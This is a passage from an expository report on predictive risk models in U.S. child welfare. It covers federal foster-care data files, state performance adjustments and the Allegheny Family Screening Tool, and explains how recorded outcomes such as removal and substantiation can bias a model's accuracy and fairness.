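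The comparison holds public insurance constant, but families on public insurance may be both poorer and more closely observed, and the result cannot separate the effects of the two. It suggests that much of the racial gap is connected with income, but does not explain why poor families have so many reports. The last row of the table shows that the racial gap remained large among the other children, nearly all of whom had private insurance. Their families range from modest earners to the very rich, so income could account for some of that gap, but the published figures do not show how much.

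The low report rate among Latino children with foreign-born mothers complicates both explanations. Only 11.9 percent of those with public insurance had a report, less than a third of the rate for white children, so poverty does not automatically lead to reports. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues point to protective factors such as older mothers and fathers who were present at the birth. They also acknowledge that immigrant families may avoid public services and so meet fewer professionals who could report them.

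The evidence suggests that both need and observation play a role, but it does not establish how much each contributes. A modeller cannot determine this from agency records, because a family in greater danger and a family under closer observation can have the same history of reports.

### Why more records do not solve the problem

A model that scores hotline calls cannot help a child whom nobody calls about. In the California study, nobody had called about 86 percent of children up to age five. Most of these children were probably safe, but the agency could not tell which ones were unsafe.

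The absence of some children from the records also affects the risk scores of those who appear. Suppose 10 percent of children in each of two groups experience maltreatment. Group A uses many public services, and the child-welfare agency learns of 60 percent of its cases. Group B uses few, and the agency learns of 20 percent. Even with no false reports, the records will show maltreatment rates of 6 percent and 2 percent. A model trained on them will rate a child in group A as three times as likely to experience maltreatment as one in group B, although the true risk is the same.

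More data from the same source would only make the wrong answer more precise. If *p* is the recorded rate and *n* the number of children, the average squared error of the estimate is:

(recorded rate − true rate)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The second term is random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For group A, the typical random error is about 0.75 percentage points with 1,000 children and 0.02 points with a million. The first term does not depend on *n*, so the estimate will stay four points too low for group A and eight points too low for group B, however many years or counties the developer adds.

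Testing the model on held-out cases would not reveal the mistake, because the same children are missing from the test data. The model could have a good AUC, the usual measure of how well it ranks cases, and still be wrong about which group is in danger.

A developer needs information from outside the agency to correct the error. If a separate study showed that the agency learns of only 20 percent of cases in group B, the developer could count each recorded case in that group five times. This assumes that the recorded cases resemble the missing ones, which is doubtful if agencies learn mainly of the most visible harm. It also requires a current, local estimate of how many cases the agency misses, and the last national estimate dates from 2006. The developer cannot apply this method to families who never appear in the records.

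## Statistical models built on the national files

Most models built on AFCARS, NCANDS and NYTD cover children an agency has already investigated or placed. Researchers have used the files to predict whether foster children will find a permanent home, whether a placement will last, and which older youth will get help preparing for adult life. The federal government also uses AFCARS and NCANDS to compare states.

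Developers of hotline screening tools use state or county records instead, partly because the national files come out too late and have no rows for children in screened-out calls. The files also hold few details of each report and identify people by coded numbers, so a hotline worker could not look up Dana Carter, the mother in the invented family, by name. A developer could avoid the delay and the coded numbers by training a model on the national files and running it on an agency's own database, but the model would be trained without screened-out calls and then used to help decide which calls to screen out.

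### How the federal government compares states

The most consequential official use of the national files is in the Child and Family Services Reviews, where ACF compares each state's results with national figures. To make the comparison fairer, ACF adjusts the results for a few factors that states can hardly control. For example, a state with many teenagers in foster care can expect different results from one with many babies. The federal instructions, *Statewide Assessment*, require states to explain their adjusted results in the self-assessment they write for the review.

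There are seven measures. "Permanency" means that a child leaves foster care to live with parents or other relatives, is adopted, or gets a guardian. The national figures below come from the Administration for Children and Families' *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators Workbook* (2026), and the adjustments come from its *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators Data Dictionary* (2022).

| Measure | National figure | Adjusted for |
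|---|---|---|
| Maltreatment in foster care | 9.07 substantiated reports per 100,000 days | Age |
| Repeat maltreatment within 12 months | 9.7% | Age |
| Permanency within 12 months of entering care | 35.2% | Age, the state's rate of entry into care |
| Permanency within the next 12 months, after 12–23 months in care | 43.8% | Age |
| Permanency within the next 12 months, after 24 months or more in care | 37.3% | Age |
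| Return to care within 12 months of leaving | 5.6% | Age |
| Placement moves | 4.48 per 1,000 days | Age |

The entry rate matters because a state that removes few children probably removes mainly those in the most serious situations, who may take longer to go home. ACF does not adjust for poverty, race, disability or the reason for removal.

The adjustment uses a multilevel model, which treats children as grouped within states. For a yes-or-no outcome such as permanency, a simplified version is:

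log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (age) + *u*

Here *p* is a child's chance of the outcome, *a* and *b* are the same for every state, and *u* is the state's own effect. The model assumes that the state effects are scattered around zero in a bell curve. It then produces two totals for each state. The predicted total uses the state's own *u*, while the expected total sets *u* to zero, which gives the result an average state would have with the same children. The adjusted result is:

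(predicted total / expected total) × national figure

Suppose 1,000 children enter care in a state, and the model gives an expected count of 400 reaching permanency within a year and a predicted count of 360. The ratio of predicted to expected is 0.9, so the state's adjusted result is 0.9 times the national figure of 35.2 percent, or 31.7 percent. ACF also calculates a 95 percent confidence interval, and rates a state better or worse than the nation only if the whole interval lies on one side of the national figure.

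Adjusting for children's ages can change whether a state does better or worse than the nation. In an example in the federal workbook, 405 of a state's 1,200 children (33.8 percent) reach permanency within a year. The state's adjusted result is 42.2 percent, better than the nation, if it has unusually many young children, but 30.1 percent, which is worse, if it has unusually many older ones.

The model also pulls small states' rates towards the average. The District of Columbia had one substantiated report of maltreatment in 150,777 days of foster care, or 0.66 per 100,000 days. Its adjusted rate is 2.94, more than four times as high, because a single report is weak evidence that foster care there is exceptionally safe. In most states, the adjusted rate on this measure is only 1.3 to 1.4 times the observed rate.

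The adjusted rate is higher than the observed rate in every state with a result. This is probably because the model compares each state with an average state, while the national figure pools all children, including those in large states with high rates such as Illinois and New York. The median state had an observed rate of 7.19, well below the national 9.07, so multiplying by the national figure raises every state's result. Age cannot explain the pattern, because children cannot be unusually young or old in every state. Washington's observed rate of 7.84 was better than the national figure, but the state was rated "worse" because its adjusted rate was 10.73.

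The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) warns against comparing observed results with the national figure, because observed results are not adjusted for factors that states have little control over, such as the children's ages. The warning now matters to more people, because ACF opened a public dashboard of state results on January 26, 2026, according to its *ACF Marks 180 Days of Action* (2026). ACF publishes the code for the observed results, but according to its *Statewide Data Indicator Syntax Zip File* page, states cannot replicate the adjusted ones because the model needs child-level data from the whole country.

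### Which states ACF leaves out

Before calculating the results, ACF runs eleven checks on the AFCARS data and five on the NCANDS data. It excludes a state from a measure if the data exceed the limit on any check that applies. For example, ACF excludes a state if:

- more than 40 percent of the children in one six-month AFCARS file have no match in the next
- more than 10 percent have no exit date but are missing from the next file
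- more than 5 percent have no date of birth, removal date or number of placements
- more than 95 percent are on their first removal, which suggests that the state is not connecting children to their earlier stays
- fewer than 1 percent of maltreatment victims match a victim in the next year's NCANDS file

In the March 2026 results, ACF excluded Pennsylvania and Puerto Rico from six of the seven measures, and Washington and Wyoming from five. It excluded the most jurisdictions, eight, from the measure of children returning to care.

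These checks can be hard to interpret. In Wyoming's file for the period ending September 2023, 44.4 percent of children had no match in the next file. Some mismatch is normal because children who leave care drop out of the data. Illinois, where only 13.5 percent of children reach permanency within a year, had mismatch rates of 12 to 16 percent. Wyoming's higher rate could mean that the state changed children's ID numbers, that many children left care quickly, or both.

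The checks detect missing and contradictory data but not suspicious clusters of dates. A state could pass them all with thousands of false removal dates like those of July 28, 1997, as long as each date fell between the child's birth and exit.

### Predicting which foster youth receive services

NYTD records federally funded services known as "Chafee" services. Yan, Sage and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Social Science Approach to Understanding Predictors of Chafee Service Receipt*, linked AFCARS to NYTD to find out who gets them. They started with 687,368 children in the fiscal 2018 data and reduced the sample to 80,714, mostly by excluding those under 14 and those who had spent less than six months of the year in care. They also excluded North Carolina and Puerto Rico, which had no recorded services.

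The researchers used 61 variables to predict how many of 14 types of service each young person received that year. Their best model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They split the data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

The typical error (the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes) was 2.18 services. That was 25.5 percent lower than the error from predicting the average for young people of the same age, race and type of county. The error is still large, given that 54 percent of the youth received no services and 82 percent received five or fewer.

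About 70 percent of the model's variables changed the average prediction by no more than 0.01 services, and the reasons for a child's removal had no measurable value. The model relied mainly on the number of services the youth had received the year before, the youth's age, and the state. Much of what it had learned was that young people who already receive services tend to keep receiving them. Without data on the previous year's services, its advantage over simpler methods fell from around 20 percent to around 5 percent.

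Yan and colleagues wanted to understand how agencies distribute services, and they caution against using the model to make decisions. Some of its features come from the same year as the outcome, so the model does not forecast. Using it to allocate services would also have favoured white youth over Black youth, whereas using the simple averages would not.

The journal version, *A computational social science approach to understanding predictors of Chafee service receipt* (Yan, Hall and colleagues, 2024), adds that the same service label can cover very different amounts of help. "Career preparation" could mean a five-minute talk about professionalism or months of intensive help with finding a job. It cites a 2017 survey in which some states ticked several boxes under each heading and others ticked very few. A young person with six recorded services may therefore have had less help than one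 with two.

### Permanency, placements and repeat reports

In *Utilizing predictive modeling to enhance policy and practice*, Elgin (2018) reported that a boosted-tree model predicted with 97.66 percent accuracy whether foster children would achieve permanency. The model used data on 233,633 children who left care in 2013.

Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUC when one outcome is much more common. In fiscal 2025, about 88 percent of the children who left care went to parents, relatives, adoptive families or guardians, so a rule that predicted permanency for every child would have been about 88 percent accurate. If the share was similar in 2013, Elgin's model made about one-fifth as many errors as that rule would have.

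Even so, the figure is weak evidence of how well an agency could predict permanency for a child who has just entered care. The sample excludes children who were still waiting. Also, the AFCARS row for a child who has left care describes the situation on the last day, when the outcome may be obvious, as when a youth is turning 18 and has a plan of "emancipation."

Forecasting years ahead is much harder. *Predicting youth at high risk of aging out of foster care* used California's own records from 1991 to 2018. The 30 percent of youth with the highest scores included half of those who left care without permanency four to six years later, but about four in ten of the youth in that high-scoring group did not leave care that way.

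*Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care* (Highsmith 2024), an unfinished draft last revised in August 2025, uses national data to predict whether a placement will last until the child goes home, is adopted by the foster family or ages out. Highsmith then simulates a matching system that avoids a placement if the caseworker and the model would both prefer another. In a preliminary simulation, the share of lasting placements rose by 7.8 percentage points, or 7 points after an allowance for prediction error. But the simulation assumed that caseworkers match children and foster parents by race, instead of using caseworkers' real choices. Older AFCARS files also omit many short placements, which could make any model of this kind too optimistic.

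Research on repeat maltreatment has mostly described patterns instead of scoring individual children. ASPE's *Rereporting and Recurrence of Child Maltreatment*, a federal study of NCANDS data from several states for 1998 to 2002, found that agencies received another report on about a third of children within five years, usually within a few months of the first. *Benefits of longitudinally linked national records* (2025) describes RAPIDS, a more recent data set that joins NCANDS reports to AFCARS foster-care records. Linking the records makes it easier to study which reported children later enter care, at least while they stay in one state.

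### When a model learns how a state keeps records

Pooling data from many states gives a developer more cases, but the same field can mean different things in different states. Suppose two states each investigate 1,000 children. In each state, 200 children have a parent with a serious drug problem, and 30 percent of those children enter foster care, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. Caseworkers in state A tick "drug abuse" only for a serious problem. Caseworkers in state B tick it for any drug use, which adds 300 children whose parents use drugs occasionally.

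| | State A | State B | Both states pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with the box ticked | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Share of them removed | 30% | 15% | 19.3% |
| Children without it | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Share of them removed | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A model trained on the pooled data would give every child whose box is ticked a 19.3 percent chance of removal, which is much too low in state A and too high in state B. It would predict about 79 removals in state A and 121 in state B, although each state has 100. The children are in the same situations, so the whole difference comes from how caseworkers use the box.

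A logistic regression with one weight for the box and one for the state would predict the right total for each state. However, it would still give children in state A whose box is ticked a 26 percent chance of removal instead of 30, and children in state B whose box is unticked a 3 percent chance instead of 5. Correcting these errors requires a separate weight for the box in each state, and a developer who does this for every field loses most of the benefit of pooling the states' data.

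Yan and colleagues may have had this problem. Their early models relied so heavily on the characteristics of foster families that they made no use of variables known to matter, such as the type of placement. The researchers suspected, but could not confirm, that states coded these fields differently for youth who were not living with a foster family. After they removed the fields, the predictions were about as accurate. The importance of the state in their final model could also reflect either real differences in funding and services or differences in how states record data.

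The federal performance measures have the same weakness. Pennsylvania's adjusted rate of repeat maltreatment is 5.2 percent, which ACF rates as better than the nation, while New York's is 22.4 percent. But Pennsylvania does not send its less serious neglect reports to NCANDS. If a child there has a substantiated abuse report in March and a less serious neglect report in August, the August report does not count as a repeat. Adjusting for age cannot correct this, so the model's estimate of the state's performance includes the difference in reporting. ACF's data checks did not exclude any state from this measure.

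ACF does correct for some known differences. When a trial home visit ends with the child going home for good, ACF ignores any time in the visit beyond 30 days. Leo Carter, the invented two-year-old, went home after 333 days, but his recorded stay would be 375 days if his state kept legal responsibility for another six weeks. If the state records those 42 days as a trial home visit, ACF subtracts 12 of them, and his 363-day stay counts as permanency within a year. Otherwise, his stay remains 375 days and does not count.

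Changes in practice can cause similar errors within one state. A model trained before a change in screening rules or standards of evidence may make errors on later records. Child Welfare Monitor argues that state policy affects the national counts too much for them to show trends in actual maltreatment.

A developer can test for the pooling problem by holding out a whole state instead of a random selection of children. A model trained on state A and tested on state B would predict 175 removals instead of 100, and the mistake would be obvious. Random splits such as the one Yan and colleagues used can hide the problem, because children from the same states usually appear in both the training and test data.

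## Risk models built on state and county case records

An agency that trains a model on its own records avoids mixing data from states that use the same field in different ways. It also has the screened-out calls, names and recent entries that the national files lack. The best-documented model of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used it since August 2016.

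### Turning case files into a training table

A case-management system keeps calls, people, investigations and placements in separate tables. To train a model, a developer has to combine them into one table with one row per prediction. The steps below follow the Allegheny design and use the invented Carter family as an example.

The developer first chooses a decision and its date. For a hotline model, the decision is whether to screen in a report, and the date is the day of the call. Suppose the doctor called about Leo on May 12, 2025. Each child in a report gets a separate row, so this call produces one row for Leo and one for Maya.

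Next, the developer links the people in the report to their other records. Dana's ID number leads to the teacher's call of October 8, 2024, which named Maya but not Leo. If the agency has jail or birth records, the developer searches those for the family too.

The developer then calculates the features, using only what the agency knew on May 12. Allegheny's developers looked back over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days. The teacher called 216 days before the doctor, so her call counts only in the 365- and 548-day periods. The investigator's May 30 entry about Dana's drug use and the June 20 finding of neglect came too late to use.

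The label comes from later records. Here it is 1 if the child enters foster care within two years of the call and 0 otherwise.

| Entry | Leo's row | Maya's row |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the decision | May 12, 2025 | May 12, 2025 |
| Age group | 1–2 | 6–8 |
| Caller is medical staff | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier calls naming this child, past 180 days | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier calls naming this child, past 365 days | 0 | 1 |
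| Earlier calls naming another child in this report, past 365 days | 1 | 0 |
| Label: removal by May 12, 2027 | 1 | 0 so far |

Maya's label is provisional because she could still enter foster care before May 2027. A developer who kept recent reports followed by a removal but dropped recent reports without one would make removal look too common. Leaving out every report less than two years old is safer.

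The teacher's call has no row in the training data for removals, even though Leo entered foster care seven months later. Allegheny's developers trained the removal model only on screened-in reports because they wanted to estimate a child's chance of removal if the agency investigates.

Finally, the developer splits the rows, fits the model on one part and tests it on the other. Rows from the same family need to stay in the same part. Allegheny's developers discovered why after their tool was in use.

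### Allegheny County's data

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) had an unusual advantage because it had already joined the records of many public programmes in a data warehouse. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from 29 programme areas. The county has only 1.2 million residents, though the records presumably cover some people who have died or moved away.

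Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes the first version of the tool, built by a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team combined child-welfare records from KIDS, the county's case-management system, with records of jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioural health services, and with the poverty rate in each ZIP code.

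The age of KIDS limited how many cases the team could use. The county had switched to it in 2008, and the team's data ran from that September to April 2016. Each report needed 548 days of prior history and two years of follow-up, so the usable reports ran from April 2010 to April 2014. This left four years of training cases from more than seven years of records.

The four years of data described in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) contain 76,964 rows, covering 36,840 reports and 47,305 children. Some history was already missing because state law required the county to expunge the more serious reports, which allege abuse or severe neglect, after a certain time. The older years therefore had fewer of these reports, and a child whose report had been expunged could appear to have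 no history.

The team created more than 800 candidate features. Even quite simple records can produce this many. For example, counting four kinds of event over four periods for people in five roles (such as parent or alleged perpetrator) gives 80 features.

To choose among them, the team used the t-ratio, which measures how clearly a feature's weight differs from zero. They dropped features with a t-ratio below 1.6, then refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept those above 2.2. That left 71 features in the removal model. A useless feature has about an 11 percent chance of passing the first cut-off, counting both positive and negative weights, so nearly 90 out of 800 such features would pass. The second round should remove most of these. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit of the tool's design, highlights the team's description of the cut-offs as "rather arbitrary".

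The second version replaced the first in November 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, list its 126 features, which fall into these groups:

| Source | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Current report: people and circumstances | 26 | Ages, number of parents named, time of day |
| Current report: allegations | 14 | Caregiver substance abuse, truancy |
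| Earlier child-welfare records | 31 | Calls in the past 90 days, earlier placements |
| Birth record | 20 | Mother's education, smoking, who paid for the birth |
| County jail | 13 | Months in jail in the past year |
| Juvenile probation | 12 | On probation at the time of the call |
| Neighbourhood poverty | 4 | Poverty rate above 30 percent |
| Behavioural health | 3 | No recorded history of services |
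| Existing county client number | 3 | Child already had a number before the call |

Child-welfare records supply 71 of the model's 126 inputs. The table cannot show how much each group matters, because the county provides the model's weights only on request.

If the data for a feature are missing, the model treats the feature as zero, although many groups include an extra feature that marks missing data. Neither measure accounts for events outside the county. If Dana had spent three months in jail in Ohio, her Allegheny jail record would be complete and would correctly show zero months, so the model would treat her as someone who had never been in jail.

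### Why the tool predicts removal

The team considered several labels. Deaths and life-threatening injuries would have been the most objective, but between April 2010 and February 2015 only 21 children had such an event more than 50 days after a report. Substantiation was also unsuitable because it had little meaning for Pennsylvania's less serious reports, which made up most of the total.

Two models scored each hotline report. The first estimated the child's chance of removal within two years if the agency screened in the report. The second estimated the chance of another report within two years if the agency screened out the current one. The hotline worker saw the higher of the two scores.

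Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the second model, which predicted re-reports, in 2018 because repeated calls sometimes came from custody disputes and Black children were more over-represented among new reports than at any later step. The re-report scores also added nothing to the removal scores when the team compared both with children's hospital visits for injuries.

One practical advantage of using removal as the label is that hotline workers do not decide on removals, so a worker who sees a high score cannot directly make the prediction come true. But removal reflects a decision by caseworkers and a court and does not directly measure harm.

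### Scores from 1 to 20

The model estimates each child's chance of removal, and the tool converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 percent of the children in the development data, so a 20 means the child's estimated risk is in the top 5 percent. The report gets the highest score of any child in it.

This rule gives larger families higher scores. About 15 percent of children score 18 or more. If two children's scores were independent, the chance that at least one scored 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent. Siblings share many features, so the true figure is lower, but still above 15 percent.

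For the highest-risk reports, the second version shows the hotline worker a "high-risk protocol" message instead of a number and recommends an investigation. A supervisor can overrule the recommendation. In the test data, 23.8 percent of reports qualified for the message. At least one child was removed within two years in 47.6 percent of these, so slightly more than half were false alarms by this measure. The flagged reports made up only 53.7 percent of all reports that led to a removal.

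The county introduced a third version in July 2019. It was still the most recent when Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) described the tool in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. This version predicts the same outcome, court-ordered removal within two years, and does not use race as a feature.

### How accurate the tool is

The team first reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.77 for the removal model, depending on the method and on whether they included race. Chouldechova and colleagues, who included several of the tool's developers, later found two mistakes in the test that had made these figures too high.

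The team's more important mistake was splitting the data by row, so one sibling could be in the training data and another in the test data. Siblings share a parent's history and often enter foster care together, so a model can predict the second child's outcome well partly because it was trained on the first child's. That doesn't help with families who aren't in the training data. The other mistake was choosing the 71 features using all the data, including the test cases.

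Chouldechova and colleagues rebuilt the model without these mistakes and got an AUC of 0.74. The error had affected the estimate of the tool's accuracy but not its scores.

They also tried more complex methods, as Vaithianathan and colleagues did when they built the second version with somewhat different data:

| Method | AUC in the 2018 paper | AUC in the 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
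| Rebuilt first version | 0.74 | – |
| LASSO | – | 0.76 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Ordinary logistic regression did worst, probably because it gave weight to hundreds of features that matched the training cases by chance. LASSO is a form of logistic regression that discourages this. In training, the computer minimises:

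prediction error + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … )

Each *w* is the weight of one feature, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. A feature gets a weight of zero if including it would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error. In Allegheny, this reduced the number of features from 451 to 126.

XGBoost's advantage disappeared in the 2019 test, so the county lost no measurable accuracy by choosing LASSO, which is easier to install and check.

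The AUC for the second version was slightly lower for Black children (0.74) than for other children (0.77). In the rebuilt first version, about 50 percent of Black children with a score of 20 entered foster care within two years, compared with 30 percent of white children with the same score. A white child who scored 20 had roughly the same risk as a Black child who scored 18.

The tests used reports from 2010 to 2014, and Pennsylvania broadened its definition of abuse and its list of mandatory reporters at the end of 2014. Because a random split draws training and test cases from the same years, it cannot measure how well a model performs after such a change.

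### What linked data add

Few developers have data as broad as Allegheny's, so it matters whether adding jail, health and benefit records makes predictions much better. The cleanest test would be to train the same model on the same children with and without the linked records, but the published comparisons are less direct.

The model can be compared with a simple rule that would classify a report as high-risk if anyone in it had been in at least two other reports in the past year. This rule would select 21 percent of the sample. Of those selected, 15 percent entered foster care within two years, compared with 27 percent of the same number with the highest model scores. The model also makes much fuller use of the child-welfare records than the rule does, so the linked data may account for only part of its better performance.

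For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues removed the benefit records and most of the behavioural health data, and added birth records and the current allegations. The AUC was 0.76, slightly above the corrected 0.74 for the first version, so detailed benefit records were evidently not needed to match the earlier accuracy. But the team also changed the method, and the new model still included information about poverty, such as whether Medicaid had paid for the child's birth.

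The team removed those records because the benefit data no longer matched the training data and the county's systems had begun to classify behavioural health diagnoses differently. If a model learns the weight for "depression" under one definition and then receives data that use another, its scores can be wrong without any error message. Each additional data source adds to this risk.

When the county's developers built the first version of the model, they had access to birth, homelessness and some school records but had not tested them. They predicted that adding these records would not make the model much more accurate.

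### California, Colorado and Eckerd

Los Angeles County built its model on data from CWS/CMS, California's case-management system. The county's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) launched the model in three offices in August 2021, according to LA DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022). LA DCFS's *Appendix A. Risk Stratified Model Features* (2022) lists the number of children in the report and the type of allegation, with separate entries for "severe neglect" and "general neglect", among the model's roughly 300 features.

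The Los Angeles tool has a reported AUC of 0.83, well above Allegheny's. The two models cover different children and decisions, so the gap does not show that linked data are useless. The Los Angeles tool alerts supervisors to complex cases after the agency has opened an investigation. It can therefore be trained on the same kind of case that it will score, whereas Allegheny's removal model is trained on investigated reports but scores reports that the county may not investigate.

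The county's public description of the outcome is also vague. *Child abuse risk analysis tool flags families that need enhanced social services* refers to children at risk of "maltreatment or being placed in foster care", which could cover several labels. In July 2025 the county also began using the model for what LA DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026) calls Enhanced Referral Review.

An earlier project at the University of Southern California tested what child-protection records could do on their own. The researchers compared their model with the Structured Decision Making form that California caseworkers already filled in. Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), a research summary, gives the results for the 7 percent of children whom each method rated "very high risk":

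| Later outcome | Highest-risk group: model | Highest-risk group: form |
|---|---|---|
| Foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three more reports | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| Substantiated abuse | 33.0% | 12.8% |

This is good evidence that a model can beat a form without any jail, health or benefit data. The 2017 Allegheny report's comparison of the Allegheny model with the California form is less convincing, because the two groups of children lived in different states and the researchers followed them for different lengths of time.

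Three Colorado counties, Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe, also use predictive models. Larimer's model scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal, according to *Better Together* (2025), a paper on a field experiment in the county.

Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a model from the non-profit Eckerd, is meant to identify children at high risk of death or serious injury. In 2017 Allegheny County's Department of Human Services found very little public information about how well this model or those of the software company SAS performed.

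Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are so rare that false alarms are almost unavoidable when predicting them. In the Allegheny data, about one row in 1,000 belonged to a child who died or nearly died from maltreatment at some point. If a model flagged 5 percent of 100,000 rows, including half of the 100 belonging to these children, 50 of its 5,000 warnings would be correct and 99 percent would be false alarms.

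### What developers found in the data

For *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, Teixeira and Boyas (2017) completed 12 full interviews with agencies, software vendors and researchers on behalf of ASPE, the policy research office of the federal health department. Most of the agencies had only recently started working on predictive analytics, and none would comment on how accurate its models were, so readers can learn more from the interviews about how to build a model than about whether it works.

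Every agency said poor data quality was a significant problem. They repeatedly mentioned duplicate records for the same person. When a Social Security number is missing, merging these records requires probabilistic matching, which can be a large project in itself.

Getting data from other agencies was also slow. Privacy laws differed, and officials disagreed about what the laws allowed. Agencies that had started building a data warehouse needed more than two years on average to finish one. Three agencies were using only their own data in the meantime.

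Even a completed agreement might not provide data quickly enough. Two agencies said a new copy of the data every few months would be useful for research but not for decisions about families, because a model would miss events such as a parent's recent arrest.

Teixeira and Boyas also found that fields outside AFCARS and NCANDS were especially messy. Federal reporting seems to have made some fields more consistent, although auditors found many errors in them. A state's full database gives a developer more detail, but much of it comes from fields that no federal reviewer has checked. A modelling project had the benefit of forcing agencies to clean up their records. Some interviewees also wanted federal advice on what else to record if they planned to build models.

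The records also influence which features developers use. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare*, examined 50 publications, 28 of which aimed to predict future maltreatment. They counted how many used each kind of feature:

| Kind of feature | Publications out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Child's traumatic experiences, including abuse | 30 |
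| Child's behavioural or emotional needs | 26 |
| Parents' needs and risky behaviour | 26 |
| Child's strengths | 11 |
| Foster parents' characteristics | 4 |
| Agency's characteristics, such as vacancies | 2 |
| Caseworker's characteristics, such as caseload | 1 |

Saxena and colleagues cite research linking caseworker turnover to unstable placements, and a San Diego study in which 70 percent of placement moves resulted from policy or other features of the system. A model that omits these factors can attribute a failed placement only to the child or the family.

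Saxena and colleagues noticed that features about children became more common after 1995, and suggested that this was because SACWIS documented them well. The timing is weak evidence for this, because many states did not start building a SACWIS until 1996 or 1997, and 30 of the 50 publications used questionnaires designed to measure a family's needs or risks.

Allegheny's feature list is evidence that developers favour what is easy to extract. Its history features are mostly counts of dated events, such as calls, findings, case openings and placements, which a computer can tally in seconds. Nothing in the list measures whether a parent completed a treatment programme or whether a grandmother helps in the evenings. Convenience cannot explain every gap, though. The list also omits the number of caseworkers a family has had, even though case-management systems often store the ID number of the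 worker who made each entry, so a developer could count them.

### What a good AUC means here

An AUC of 0.76 means that the information available on the day of a call helps predict what the agency will record over the next two years, but the AUC does not measure how much of that accuracy comes from danger to the child and how much from the agency's habits.

Suppose 1,000 children are all in equal danger, and half of them have been the subject of an earlier call. Caseworkers treat the earlier call as a warning sign and remove 20 percent of those children, compared with 5 percent of the others. A model whose only feature is the earlier call would have an AUC of 0.67. It would predict removals fairly well, even though the children it scored higher were in no more danger than the rest.

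Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may partly predict the system's response, so they also compared its scores with hospital records. The county's current public description, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, however, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years", although the model is trained to predict removal.

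The AUC also covers only some of the reports that the tool has to score. The second version's development data had 82,211 rows, but the team trained and tested it on only the 45,801 from screened-in reports. The other 44 percent came from reports that were screened out. Hotline workers use the tool to decide whether to investigate such reports, but the published AUC does not measure how well it ranks them.

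## Studies of what the recorded outcomes measure

A model with a good AUC predicts what an agency will record. Whether it also predicts harm to children depends on its label. The labels available in case records are mostly new reports, substantiated findings and removals. These are decisions by callers, caseworkers and courts, and they depend on more than what happened to the child.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 children each, and 50 children in each group suffer harm. The agency acts on 40 percent of the harm in group A and 80 percent in group B. The records then contain 20 cases from A and 40 from B, or rates of 2 and 4 percent. A model trained on these records would predict twice the risk for children in group B, although the true rate is 5 percent in both groups. As with children who are missing from the records, a test on held-out cases would not reveal the mistake.

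Agencies also act on some families where no harm occurred. In general:

recorded rate = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

The recorded rate depends on the share of children who suffer harm (*h*), the share of those children on whom the agency acts (*a*), and the share of unharmed children on whom it acts (*f*). The records give only the rate itself, so a difference between two groups, counties or years could come from any of the three.

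### New reports

A new report requires somebody to call, so it partly measures who is watching the family. Fuller and Nieto (2009), in *Substantiation and Maltreatment Rereporting*, studied 188,471 Illinois children after a first investigation. Cross, Fluke and colleagues (2010) give more of the results in *Rethinking child protective services substantiation*, a joint conference presentation. Children reported by social service workers were more likely to be reported again within a year than children reported by relatives, neighbours, police or medical staff. The families reported by social service workers may have had more problems, or the workers may have kept seeing them and called again.

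Agency policy also affects whether families are reported again. Keo's *Differential Response in Child Welfare* compared states that introduced alternative responses with states that did not, and found that the policy made another report within three years less likely. Families may have become safer, or people may have called about them less often.

In 2018, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, dropped its model for predicting new reports, partly because of custody disputes and racial differences in who gets reported. Vaithianathan and colleagues add that hotline workers were less convinced that calls with high scores on this model needed investigation.

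### Substantiation

Brett Drake investigated child maltreatment reports in the late 1980s and noticed that some of his unsubstantiated cases worried him more than some of the substantiated ones. Later, as a professor, he proposed that substantiation requires both enough harm or risk to count as maltreatment and enough evidence to show it. In *Unraveling "unsubstantiated"*, he objects to using substantiation as a measure of whether a report was appropriate.

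Two cases from the presentation illustrate the difference between harm and evidence. In the first, a child has a bruise in the shape of a belt buckle and the father admits hitting him, so there is both harm and evidence. In the second, another child dies in a family with a history of neglect, and the diagnosis is possible sudden infant death syndrome. The harm is extreme, but there may be no evidence that anyone caused it.

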